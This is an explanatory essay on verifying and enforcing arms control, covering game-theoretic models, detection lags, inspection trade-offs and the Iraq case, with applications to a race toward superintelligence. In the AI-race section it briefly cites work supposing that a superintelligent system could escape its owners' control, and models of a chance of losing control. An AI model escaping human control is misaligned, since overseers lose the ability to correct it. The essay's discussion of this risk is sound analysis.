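# Verifying and enforcing arms control on military AI and other emerging technologies

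## What must an agreement do to slow an arms race?

Arms control is military cooperation between potential enemies. They may agree to cap a weapon, give it up, refrain from using it in certain ways, or simply tell each other what they are building. In 1961, the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin defined arms control as any such cooperation that serves to make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, or less costly to prepare for. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), calls this the most generally accepted definition and points out that it is based on an agreement's goals rather than its content.

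Arms control differs from disarmament because it does not necessarily reduce the number of weapons. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, the political scientist Robert Jervis recalls that in the late 1950s people regarded disarmament and military policy as separate, if not opposed, pursuits. Schelling and Halperin held that a sensible defence planner and a sensible negotiator often want the same thing, such as forces that an enemy cannot destroy in a surprise attack. *The Future of Arms Control*, an early article in the journal *Operations Research*, left open whether arms control would lower the level of armament at all.

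No court or police force has authority over the parties to an arms control agreement, so if one of them cheats, the others have to find out and respond themselves. Governments have faced this problem with limits on battleships, nuclear missiles and germ weapons, and they would face it again with limits on military artificial intelligence (AI) or on the training of the most powerful AI models.

### Four kinds of agreement

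Caps and bans on possession are the most familiar kind of limit. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty instead capped missile defences. According to *Why Arms Control?* (Wolfsthal 2020), each side could keep two sites, later one, with at most a hundred interceptors.

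Limits on using a weapon don't stop states from acquiring it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, prohibited the use of poison gas in war but not its production or storage. Limits on testing or production take effect earlier, since a military will hesitate to rely on a design it has never tested. The best-known example is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the US Senate rejected but the United States has followed anyway. Dodge (2026) complains in *Enduring Arms Control Myths* that America's adversaries have not shown the same restraint.

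Finally, states can exchange information without limiting anything. They may announce missile launches in advance or set up a hotline between capitals. Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures. In practice, agreements mix these approaches. New START, the US-Russian treaty of 2010, combined caps on long-range nuclear forces with data exchanges, notifications and inspections.

Whether an agreement bans a weapon, caps its numbers or limits its use affects what the parties have to observe. Finding one missile of a forbidden type proves that a state has broken a ban, while checking a cap requires counting the missiles. A breach of a limit on use often becomes known quickly, but only after the weapon has done harm.

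### The security dilemma and the arming game

States can fall into an arms race that none of them wanted. The classic explanation, from *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but a navy built for protection can also be used to attack. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and that fleet could also raid any coast and cut off any colony, including Germany's. When Germany built a powerful navy of its own before the First World War, the British foreign secretary took it as a threat of conquest.

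Jervis also cites a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memorandum, a line to Seistan would give Britain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost if only Britain built one, and would give Russia a considerable offensive advantage if only Russia did. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off. The memorandum favoured building, but it left out the possibility that neither side would build, which is the outcome arms control is meant to achieve.

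Game theorists put all four possibilities in a table. Each cell gives the payoff to one state, here called A. Its rival's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | C (mutual restraint) | S (restraint while the other races) |
| **A arms** | T (cheating alone) | R (mutual racing) |

If T > C > R > S, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies it to a pause in advanced AI development by two countries, with numbers that show where such an ordering might come from. Survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control a further 4, which the two split evenly unless one of them advances alone and takes it all. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing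 0.2. The payoffs, each a surviving value minus a cost, are then:

- T = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
- C = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- R = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

A does better by advancing, whatever the rival does. If the rival pauses, A gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing; if the rival advances, A gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. The rival has the same incentives, so both advance and get 1.0 each, although both would have received 2.5 if they had paused. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so the figures are only illustrative.

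Some rivalries instead resemble the Stag Hunt, which Jervis takes from Rousseau. Hunters who cooperate catch a stag, and each prefers a share of it to the rabbit he could catch alone. In such a rivalry, mutual restraint is each state's first choice (C > T), and a state arms only because it fears that the other will. Reassurance could end this kind of race, so exchanging information might be enough. It would not be enough in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a state certain of its rival's restraint would still do better by cheating.

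How well either game fits real rivals is debatable. A 1983 article, *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, judged both usually inadequate and called for better models of how states enforce agreements without a higher authority. The criticism has force because the payoff table leaves out time and detection. An agreement may succeed without reducing the temptation payoff T if a state that cheats can expect to be caught and met with a response before it collects that payoff.

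### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Suppose that two neighbouring countries, Arland and Borland, each promise in a treaty to keep no more than 100 truck-mounted missile launchers.

Monitoring means collecting information about what the other party is doing. Arland photographs Borland's bases from satellites and recruits spies. This is unilateral monitoring because it doesn't require Borland's help. Treaties call the accepted forms of unilateral monitoring "national technical means". Borland also gives Arland a list of its bases and lets inspectors in, which is cooperative monitoring. The photographs and inspectors' notes show what appear to be 104 launchers, though four may be training dummies.

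Arland's government then has to judge whether Borland is complying, and this judgement is called verification. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf 2011), a guide written for the US Congress, describes this step as essentially political. The data will contain gaps, the treaty's wording may not cover dummies, and somebody has to decide whether four extra launchers matter. In the past, the United States has deemed a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it could expect to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat, even if it might miss smaller ones. Under that standard, Borland might go unpunished for four extra launchers but should not for forty.

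Enforcement is whatever keeps a state from gaining by cheating, and between sovereign states that is mainly the other side's response. If Borland has more launchers than the treaty allows, Arland can demand an explanation, and Borland may have a good one or may scrap the extra launchers. If it does neither, Arland can build more launchers itself, impose sanctions or leave the treaty. Even excellent monitoring is of little use to a government that won't take any of these steps.

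Planners worry most about breakout, a secret or sudden violation meant to gain an advantage before others can respond. Suppose 60 extra launchers would give Borland a decisive edge, its factory can make ten a month, and Arland needs four months to field a counter. Borland would reach its goal in six months, so Arland would have a response window of two months in which to detect the violation and make the political decision to respond. If the factory could make twenty a month, Borland would need only three months, and Arland would have no window, however good its inspectors were. A limit on the factory's output might then help Arland more than another monitoring satellite would.

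Another complication is that Borland's timber companies may drive the same heavy trucks as its missile brigades. Technology with both civilian and military applications is called dual-use, and finding it somewhere proves little about what its owner intends. The problem is acute for AI. Gan notes that an AI company can use the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models or do safety research. An inspector who counts the chips therefore learns how much computing capacity ("compute") the company owns, but not how the company uses it.

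### The technologies at issue

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) lists six emerging technologies that could upset the military balance: AI, lethal autonomous weapons, hypersonic weapons, directed energy, biotechnology and quantum technology. In a statement to Congress for the US Defense Intelligence Agency, Lieutenant General Adams also names microelectronics, space, cyber and unmanned systems.

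States want these technologies for different reasons. Armed forces want AI mainly to sort intelligence and plan operations faster than an opponent can. A large training run, the computation that produces an AI model, has broader appeal because the model may speed up almost any kind of research, including research on weapons and on AI itself. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without an operator, so they can keep fighting when the enemy jams the radio link. In space, states want satellites that find targets and carry messages, and ways to blind or destroy an opponent's satellites. Cyber operations allow espionage and sabotage from a distance, and the state responsible can often deny involvement. Biotechnology could lead to better vaccines and treatments for troops, but a government could also use much of the same knowledge to make a pathogen more dangerous.

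The other technologies on the list are closer to traditional weapons. Hypersonic missiles fly very fast and manoeuvre to evade defences. Lasers and microwave weapons could shoot down drones at a low cost per shot. Quantum devices might let a submarine navigate without satellites or, in the more distant future, break an adversary's codes.

Rivals watch one another in all of these fields. According to the newspaper Dawn, US intelligence agencies said in their 2025 threat assessment that China could compromise American infrastructure through cyber attacks, could target American assets in space, and sought to displace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030.

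### Do rivals have anything to agree on?

States seldom agree to limit arms. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, the date of the earliest that can be identified, or roughly seven a decade worldwide. They are only somewhat more frequent than wars between states, even though the count is broad. It includes terms that victors imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, as well as treaties that ended wars, demilitarised zones, and conventions with many members, such as the Biological Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some of the parties were on fairly good terms, so voluntary limits between well-matched enemies must be rarer still. However, Vaynman includes only written agreements, so the count leaves out unwritten restraint between two governments.

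Arming is expensive. World military spending reached $2.9 trillion in 2025, or 2.5 percent of world output, after eleven straight years of growth, according to *Military expenditure* (2026), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The United States, China and Russia accounted for 51 percent of it, according to the institute's *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026). Much of this money pays for soldiers and upkeep that no plausible treaty would limit. Even so, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) find it puzzling that states don't negotiate the outcome an arms race would produce and save themselves the expense.

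David Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that China and Russia are building up their militaries to replace the international order that the United States wants to preserve. In his view, they will not bargain those forces away for the sake of a "stability" that they reject. He borrows the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when needed least. The United States could easily sign a treaty with Britain or France, for example, but has no use for one. Trachtenberg also cites the ABM Treaty as a warning. American officials expected that limits on missile defence would remove the Soviet motive for a larger offensive force, but the greatest Soviet build-up of missiles able to strike American forces came afterwards. He does not object to talking to rivals, but he thinks it is a mistake to expect a worthwhile treaty to result.

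In the arming game, this claim means that China and Russia do not rank C above R. If that is right, no inspection scheme will help. But hostile aims alone do not settle the ranking. According to Jervis, the fundamental postulate of arms control is that hostile states almost always share important interests in military policy, because both can lose a war, and both can stumble into one if each fears that the other is about to strike first. Even in the Second World War, Germany and the Western Allies refrained from using poison gas against each other's armies. The parties also do not need the same reasons for signing. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) shows how the Nixon administration's ABM Treaty drew support from people who wanted disarmament, people who wanted stability and people who wanted an American advantage.

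Jervis still concedes much to the sceptics. A highly aggressive adversary leaves less room for agreement, and the breakthroughs of the late 1980s came while the Soviet system was liberalising, roughly as one would expect from Gray's remark. The ABM Treaty is harder to reconcile with that remark, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1972 with no such change under way.

Trachtenberg's objection therefore applies most strongly to sweeping settlements, and less to partial agreements that limit some weapons, activities or places and leave the rest of the competition unrestricted. Two governments that disagree about the future of Taiwan or Ukraine may still both prefer not to build a weapon if each would only have to match the other's, as with the railways to Seistan.

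A partial agreement can leave the parties free to expand whatever it does not limit, as happened in the build-up that Trachtenberg cites. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement, also of 1972, capped missile launchers but not the number of warheads that a missile could carry. Wolfsthal, who handled arms control on President Obama's National Security Council staff, counts this among the field's most glaring lapses, because the launcher limits did little to hold back a massive growth in deliverable warheads. The later START treaties closed the gap by assigning a number of warheads to each launcher. To slow a race, then, an agreement has to cover both the weapon that worries the parties today and whatever they would build in its place.

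## Why would a rival keep a promise that no court can enforce?

A state may keep an arms control agreement because, if it cheated, its rival would stop restraining itself too. If two states faced a Prisoner's Dilemma only once, cheating would have no later consequences and both would arm. But rivals face each other year after year, so each can practice reciprocity, making its own restraint depend on what the other has done.

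The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the idea famous with two computer tournaments, which he described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). People submitted programs to play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against one another. The simplest program, Tit for Tat, won both times. It cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives an arms control example in which each superpower could leave the other's spy satellites alone because it would otherwise lose its own.

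### How patient must the parties be?

Suppose two states play the arming game once a year. As before, each gets C a year if both show restraint and R if both race, while a state that cheats alone gets T. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a government puts on next year compared with this year. At δ = 0.9, a benefit next year counts for 90 percent of the same benefit now, and a benefit in two years for 81 percent. A government that expects to lose office soon, or doubts that the agreement will last, has a lower δ. Political scientists say that a government with a high δ has a long "shadow of the future".

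Suppose also that cheating stays hidden for L years, after which the other side finds out and both race for good. A state that keeps the agreement gets C every year, which is worth C/(1 − δ) in total. A state that cheats gets T for L years and R in every year after that:

[T(1 − δ^L) + Rδ^L] / (1 − δ)

Keeping the agreement pays at least as well as cheating if C ≥ T(1 − δ^L) + Rδ^L, which rearranges to:

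δ^L ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

If T = 5, C = 3 and R = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. To comply, the state therefore needs a δ of at least 0.50 if cheating is detected after one year, 0.79 if detection takes three years and 0.89 if it takes six. In the three-year case, a state with δ = 0.9 values the agreement at 30 and cheating at about 21, so it complies. A state with δ = 0.7 values the agreement at 10 and cheating at about 12, so it cheats.

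Faster detection can thus make up for impatience. In Fearon's version of the condition, time runs continuously and a "detection lag" replaces L. He points out that if states could detect and answer cheating instantly, cheating would bring no short-term gain and there would be no enforcement problem.

The terms of the agreement matter too. Between equally powerful states, an even split is the easiest to enforce, because a state with a poor deal has less to lose by breaking it. A weaker state will put up with worse terms because an arms race would cost it more.

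### When retaliation fails

The calculation assumes that the victim can still hurt the cheater by responding, but after a successful breakout it may not be able to. Suppose hidden cheating has a one-in-four chance of producing a permanent lead worth T every year, and otherwise ends in racing as before. After discovery, the cheater can then expect an average of 2 a year instead of 1, and the required δ rises to 0.67, 0.87 and 0.93 for the three detection times. If the chance of a permanent lead is one-half, the average is 3, the same as under the agreement, and no δ below 1 is high enough. Above one-half, a patient government has even more reason to cheat than an impatient one, because it places more value on the lead's future benefits.

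Decisive advantage is a problem for Tit for Tat, which Fearon notes can fail whenever a move now changes who will be stronger later. In his example, a faction that seizes the state after a civil war peace settlement may cripple its opponents before they can retaliate.

A state may also punish by mistake a rival that has kept its word. Downs, Rocke and Siverson, in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, list several sources of uncertainty in arms races, including imperfect intelligence and problems of interpretation. When the penalty is permanent racing, one mistake ends the agreement. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each year. With the same payoffs and δ = 0.9, an agreement that neither side breaks lasts 20 years on average and is worth about 24 to each side instead of 30.

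Finally, the victim may not want to carry out its threat, because racing hurts both sides. At δ = 0.9, racing forever is worth 10 to the victim, while returning to the agreement is worth 30. The threat does little to deter a cheater that expects to be forgiven.

Limited punishments ease both of these last problems. With the same payoffs and δ = 0.9, two years of racing followed by a return to the agreement are enough to deter cheating that is discovered after one year. Limited punishments also do less harm to the victim that imposes them, and with them an agreement with a 5 percent risk of false alarms is worth about 28. But punishments must be longer when detection is slower. Deterrence requires five years of racing if cheating stays hidden for three years, and 21 if it stays hidden for six.

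The political scientist George Downs and the statistician David Rocke made a related case for mild penalties in their book *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995). When a government signs an agreement, it can't foresee all the domestic pressures it will face. If penalties are very harsh, a single lapse may destroy the agreement, but if they are very light, governments will cheat all the time. Downs and Rocke used this to explain why the world trade rules of the time had such weak penalties. The argument applies only partly to arms control, because a lapse in tariff policy rarely threatens anyone's survival.

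Downs and Rocke also studied bargaining between states through actions rather than talks. Their article *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* cites a 1985 proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin. Under it, the United States would temporarily put half its nuclear forces out of action by sending submarines to the Antarctic, burying missile silos under 20 metres of earth and mothballing bombers. If the Soviet Union followed within six weeks, the arrangement would become permanent. In Downs and Rocke's simulations, a state making such a gesture doesn't know whether its rival will match it, respond with a smaller one or go on building. They also included some bias in how states see each other's moves, and remark that a larger bias would make tacit bargaining almost impossible.

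### Bargaining over the terms

Before states can enforce an agreement, they have to settle its terms. In Fearon's model, two states must choose between two deals. Both would rather have either deal than none, but each prefers a different one and holds out in the hope that the other will give in. Once one does, they play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma described above.

When states give more weight to the future, an agreement is easier to enforce but harder to negotiate. Each state would benefit from a better deal for many years, and a patient state loses little by holding out for one. In one of Fearon's examples, winning the dispute is worth 20 percent more than giving in, and governments discount the future by 10 percent a year. In the model's slowest case, the states take a year on average to agree. If they discounted the future by only 5 percent, they would take two years.

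Fearon uses this to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on so little in the 1950s, although both expected the rivalry to last. In June 1955, the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He argued that America's greater military potential gave it bargaining power that it should not give up for little in return. Dulles considered the race expensive but expected better terms later.

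Another political scientist, Matthew Evangelista, concluded that most American officials preferred an unlimited race to any agreement they could imagine reaching with Moscow. The memo supports Fearon's reading in Dulles's case. According to Fearon, Evangelista agrees that Dulles and President Eisenhower saw the race as costly, but argues that the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not.

Monitoring was also an obstacle in those years. The two governments had negotiated for six years over a ban on all nuclear tests, but could not agree on how many inspections to allow or how to conduct them. In 1963, they settled for a limited ban that each could check without inspectors. If one side resumed testing in the atmosphere, the other would notice and could do the same. By the time of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, satellites could monitor missile launchers, and the main dispute was over which missiles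 to count and how many each side could have.

A good record of compliance may therefore be little evidence of how well enforcement works. States rarely negotiate seriously over an agreement that they think nobody could enforce, so the record leaves out the hardest cases. Downs, Rocke and Peter Barsoom raise a similar objection in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). They accept that states mostly comply with the agreements they sign, but by Fearon's summary, they explain this by arguing that states commit themselves only as deeply as they expect to be able to enforce.

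Hard bargaining is still a problem. Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that a government that seems too eager for arms control invites its rival to demand political concessions in return, for example over Ukraine. Even with a hotline, the more Washington stresses its importance, the more China can show resolve by not answering. Weisiger adds that leaders today don't see the lack of an agreement as very harmful, whereas the Cuban Missile Crisis had made the danger of nuclear war vivid to their predecessors.

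### Would self-interest restrain states in an AI race?

Some writers argue that an agreement not to race to superintelligence, which they consider the most dangerous kind of AI race, would need little enforcement, because states that understood such a race would not want to take part. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions that they attribute to supporters of a race to build superintelligence. The first is that the state that builds it first would gain a decisive military advantage, including the power to undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents. The second is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend these assumptions, but argue that anyone who holds them should fear a race, for three reasons. A rival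 that saw the advantage coming might attack to prevent it. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control, and a race would leave little time to make it safe. Even under control, the system would give a few people enormous power over their own country.

If so, the race is a Stag Hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same, so even very imperfect verification could give it enough confidence to hold back.

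But that low figure depends on the payoffs. In another example from the same paper, the United States is close to superintelligence and believes that building it carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90 percent confident that China would not build superintelligence, and only strong verification could provide that much confidence.

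In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a state to prefer a pause. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, with ruinous results for both sides.

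Let K be the cost of such a catastrophe, measured against a safe victory worth 1. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes all). P is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If the rival pauses, a state will pause too when:

K ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))P − 1

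If the rival races, a state will pause only when:

K ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)P − 1

The table applies these formulas to evenly matched rivals (P = 0.5), using the three combinations of W and σ that Roussel and colleagues plot.

| | K needed to pause if the rival pauses | K needed to pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Winner takes all, low uncertainty** (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.59 | 8.86 |
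| **Winner takes all, more uncertainty** (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| **Smaller prize, low uncertainty** (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.81 | 5.91 |

In the first row, both states race if K is below 1.59, and both pause if it is above 8.86. Between those values, the game is a Stag Hunt, and each state will pause if it trusts the other to. But if one state has an 88 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice, and K is 2, the leader will pause and the laggard will race, since racing is its best hope of catching up.

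Even if both states in this model pause, one of them still wins, only more slowly and safely, so a pause is not quite a ban. In the lopsided case, a leader that paused would still have a 62 percent chance of beating a rival that raced. The leader therefore appears to give up less by pausing than it would in a real halt. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that their states choose only once. Neither can respond to the other's cheating, so the model shows when states would want a pause but not whether they could enforce one.

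### Leaders who expect to win, or doubt the danger

The arguments in both papers depend on leaders' fear of losing control of AI. Roussel and colleagues think this fear is growing, and cite opinion polls, warnings by scientists and the declaration 28 countries signed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. This evidence doesn't show how a government would weigh the danger against the chance of beating a rival. In September 2026, President Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

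Doubts about the danger can make a leader much less willing to join a rival's pause. Suppose a leader in the first row of the table puts the risk of losing control at 5 percent instead of 15, and everything else stays the same. That leader would join only if they considered a catastrophe almost seven times as bad as victory is good. At a risk of 1 percent, the ratio rises to about 38. A leader who takes human extinction seriously may easily accept even that ratio, but one who regards superintelligence as science fiction will not.

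A leader may also accept the danger and still expect to win. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should build a healthy lead so that it could later give up part of it to make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes both that China would not attack first and that Washington would actually use its lead for safety. But a leader who is confident on both points may value winning the race more than mutual restraint, which would make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma again.

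Reciprocity would help little at that point. A leader who expects a decisive victory also expects the loser to be unable to retaliate afterwards, so the rival would have to respond while the project was still under way. Katzke and Futerman think the prospect of war might be deterrent enough. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, because they find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless activity. They think an attack would be more likely if one side's AI systems were clearly improving at an explosive rate.

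Superintelligence might not bring a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite a later essay by Fearon arguing that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. They also cite others who expect espionage to erase any lead. If Fearon and these others are right, a state that cheated would gain less and its rival could still respond, as in the repeated game. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence now, but warn that it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

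## Why can inspections put an agreement out of reach?

Inspections can put an agreement out of reach because the access needed to verify compliance may also expose a state's military weaknesses. If Borland opens a missile base so that Arland can look for extra launchers, Arland's inspectors also see the gates, the fuel stores and the radar. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to arms control.

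Arms control is rare, and Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that states fear secret cheating, is incomplete. A government can relieve that fear by allowing inspections. If it refuses even when it has nothing to hide, inspections must pose some danger to it.

### Who arms and who watches

In Coe and Vaynman's model, Borland may build a new weapon and Arland may monitor it. (An appendix lets both states do both, with similar results.) The two are bargaining over a set of disputed issues worth 1 in each period, and a period runs as follows:

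1. Arland offers Borland a split of the disputed issues, or takes costly action. This could be war, air strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, which the model treats alike.
2. Borland opens itself to monitoring or stays closed, then accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leads to conflict.
3. If Borland has accepted, it decides whether to try to arm. An attempt may succeed or fail, and everyone learns of a success at once.
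4. If the attempt fails, Arland may or may not detect it. Detection is more likely if Borland is open.

Borland's openness also helps Arland and hurts Borland in a war or arms race between them, because inspectors may identify targets, recruit agents or discover that a feared division has no spare parts.

Without a deal, Borland stays closed and tries to arm. It stays closed to avoid helping Arland in the conflict that may follow, not to hide the arming, which Arland already expects.

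### How good must monitoring be?

In a deal, Borland agrees not to arm and Arland makes it more generous offers in return. Coe and Vaynman first consider a "closed" deal, which relies on unilateral monitoring such as satellites and spies. It is possible if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The symbols mean:

- δ: the weight each state puts on the future, as in the repeated arming game
- λ: the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period
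- τ: the chance that Arland detects a failed attempt
- S: what the two states together gain from the deal, compared with its collapse
- k: what an attempt to arm costs Borland
- W: the value of Borland's future once it has the new weapon
- V: the value of Borland's future if Arland catches and punishes it

The right-hand side is Borland's temptation to cheat, and the left-hand side is the most it can expect to lose by cheating. Arland can give Borland a reward of at most S for its restraint, because Arland would do better without a deal than with a larger reward. Borland loses this reward if its attempt to cheat succeeds, since success is public, or if the attempt fails and Arland detects it.

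Suppose δ = 0.9, k = 0.05, S = 1.2 and W − V = 5. If λ = 0.1, the temptation is 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 − 0.05, or 0.40. If failed attempts were never detected (τ = 0), Borland's expected loss would be 0.9 × 0.1 × 1.2, or about 0.11, and it would cheat. The expected loss equals the temptation when τ is about 0.30. Doubling λ to 0.2 raises the temptation to 0.85 and the τ needed to offset it to about 0.73.

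| Chance that arming succeeds in one period (λ) | Temptation to cheat | Detection needed (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 0.25 | 1.08 | 0.99 |
| 0.30 | 1.30 | impossible |

According to Coe and Vaynman's Corollary 1, states will make a closed deal if and only if satellites and spies detect enough to outweigh the temptation to cheat. That temptation depends on what cheating would achieve and how fast it would work. For example, a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs would change the balance of power much less.

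### How much openness is too much?

If satellites and spies can't detect enough, Borland can let Arland's inspectors in, which Coe and Vaynman call an "open" deal. The deal then works only if Arland prefers it to using what its inspectors have learned.

For example, take δ = 0.9 again, so that the disputed issues are worth 10 over all periods. Suppose a conflict with a closed Borland would leave Arland with 7.8 and Borland with 1, destroying the other 1.2. A newly armed Borland would get 6. Under any open deal, Borland could expel the inspectors and try to arm. With λ = 0.1, the attempt has a one-in-ten chance of yielding 6 and a nine-in-ten chance of yielding 1, so it is worth about 1.44 to Borland after costs. The deal has to give Borland at least that much, which leaves Arland no more than 8.56. If inspections taught Arland enough to make a conflict worth 9 to it, Arland would rather attack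 than keep the deal. Borland can foresee this, so it won't admit the inspectors.

According to Corollary 3, when unilateral monitoring falls short, an open deal needs enough openness to expose cheating but not so much that it invites an attack, and there may be no level that meets both conditions.

According to Corollary 2, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal nothing useful in a conflict. This holds however great the temptation to cheat, even when the weapon is fast and decisive. Coe and Vaynman reason that with perfect monitoring, Arland would immediately notice the other state arming and respond as effectively as it would have without a deal. Signing therefore doesn't weaken Arland militarily, and both states save the expense of an arms race.

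This result assumes that each period is short, so Borland has little chance of finishing the weapon before Arland can react. The last row of the table drops that assumption by setting λ = 0.3. Borland then finishes before Arland can react so often that no deal is possible, even if detection is certain. A breakout too fast for any response can therefore prevent an agreement even without a trade-off. The model also leaves out bargaining, since Arland names the terms. Fearon's patient governments, which hold out for years for a better deal, could therefore fail to agree even where Corollary 2 implies a deal.

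The trade-off is worst when inspectors would see other secrets on the way to what they need to check. Coe and Vaynman use it to explain the nuclear deal between Iran and the United States, which provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. With easy access to the bases, the United States would have learned more about Iran's compliance, but also about where to strike.

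### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and tied the lifting of sanctions to disarmament. Iraq had to declare its programmes and bore the burden of proof, as the Arms Control Association explains. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked the declarations. Inspectors had the right to go everywhere and look at everything, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer says in a talk published by the University of Oxford (2023). Iraqi officials feared that foreign intelligence services would use the inspectors' systems to spy.

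The United States had reason to demand so much access. Iraq had possessed chemical and biological weapons, had come close to building a nuclear weapon, and still had the experts to restart its programmes. It had also hidden much of this from foreign satellites and spies. Coe and Vaynman credit the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law with exposing most of the biological programme, while the Carnegie Endowment (2004) credits the inspectors' painstaking detective work.

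But the same access endangered Saddam. Washington was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him, and Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes, also protected him. In captured recordings, he and his senior officials discuss whether giving in to an inspection request would threaten the regime. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites tied to his security.

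American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, but Iraq had secretly destroyed its weapons in the summer of 1991, according to *Cheater's Dilemma*, a Belfer Center seminar announcement. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted the most intrusive inspections and the United States would not have invaded in 2003.

The book chapter *Sanctions with Inspectors* explains Iraq's behaviour differently, arguing that the chief obstacle was convincing Baghdad that sanctions would ever end. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, likewise reported that Iraq objected to open-ended monitoring because it equated inspectors with continued sanctions. If so, Iraq had little reason to cooperate even with harmless inspections, since it expected no reward. That expectation was reasonable because the US president and Congress both strongly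 backed regime change, as MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003) pointed out shortly before the invasion.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) describes how Iraq was unlikely to get sanctions relief whether it revealed more about its past weapons or kept denying them. She adds that Saddam had trouble controlling his subordinates. Even after he ordered full cooperation in August 1995, officials kept acting as if they had something to hide. Obstruction also carried little risk. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) describes how Iraqis delayed inspectors for an hour or two while they "cleansed" a site, risking nothing worse than continued sanctions and very limited strikes. According to the article, Saddam also assumed that Washington must know the true state of his programmes.

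The trade-off explains better than these accounts why Iraq obstructed inspectors most at the palaces and security offices, since resentment of sanctions should have led it to obstruct them everywhere. But the American campaign against Saddam both made inspections dangerous and cast doubt on the promise to lift sanctions, so the case can't show whether the danger or the doubt mattered more.

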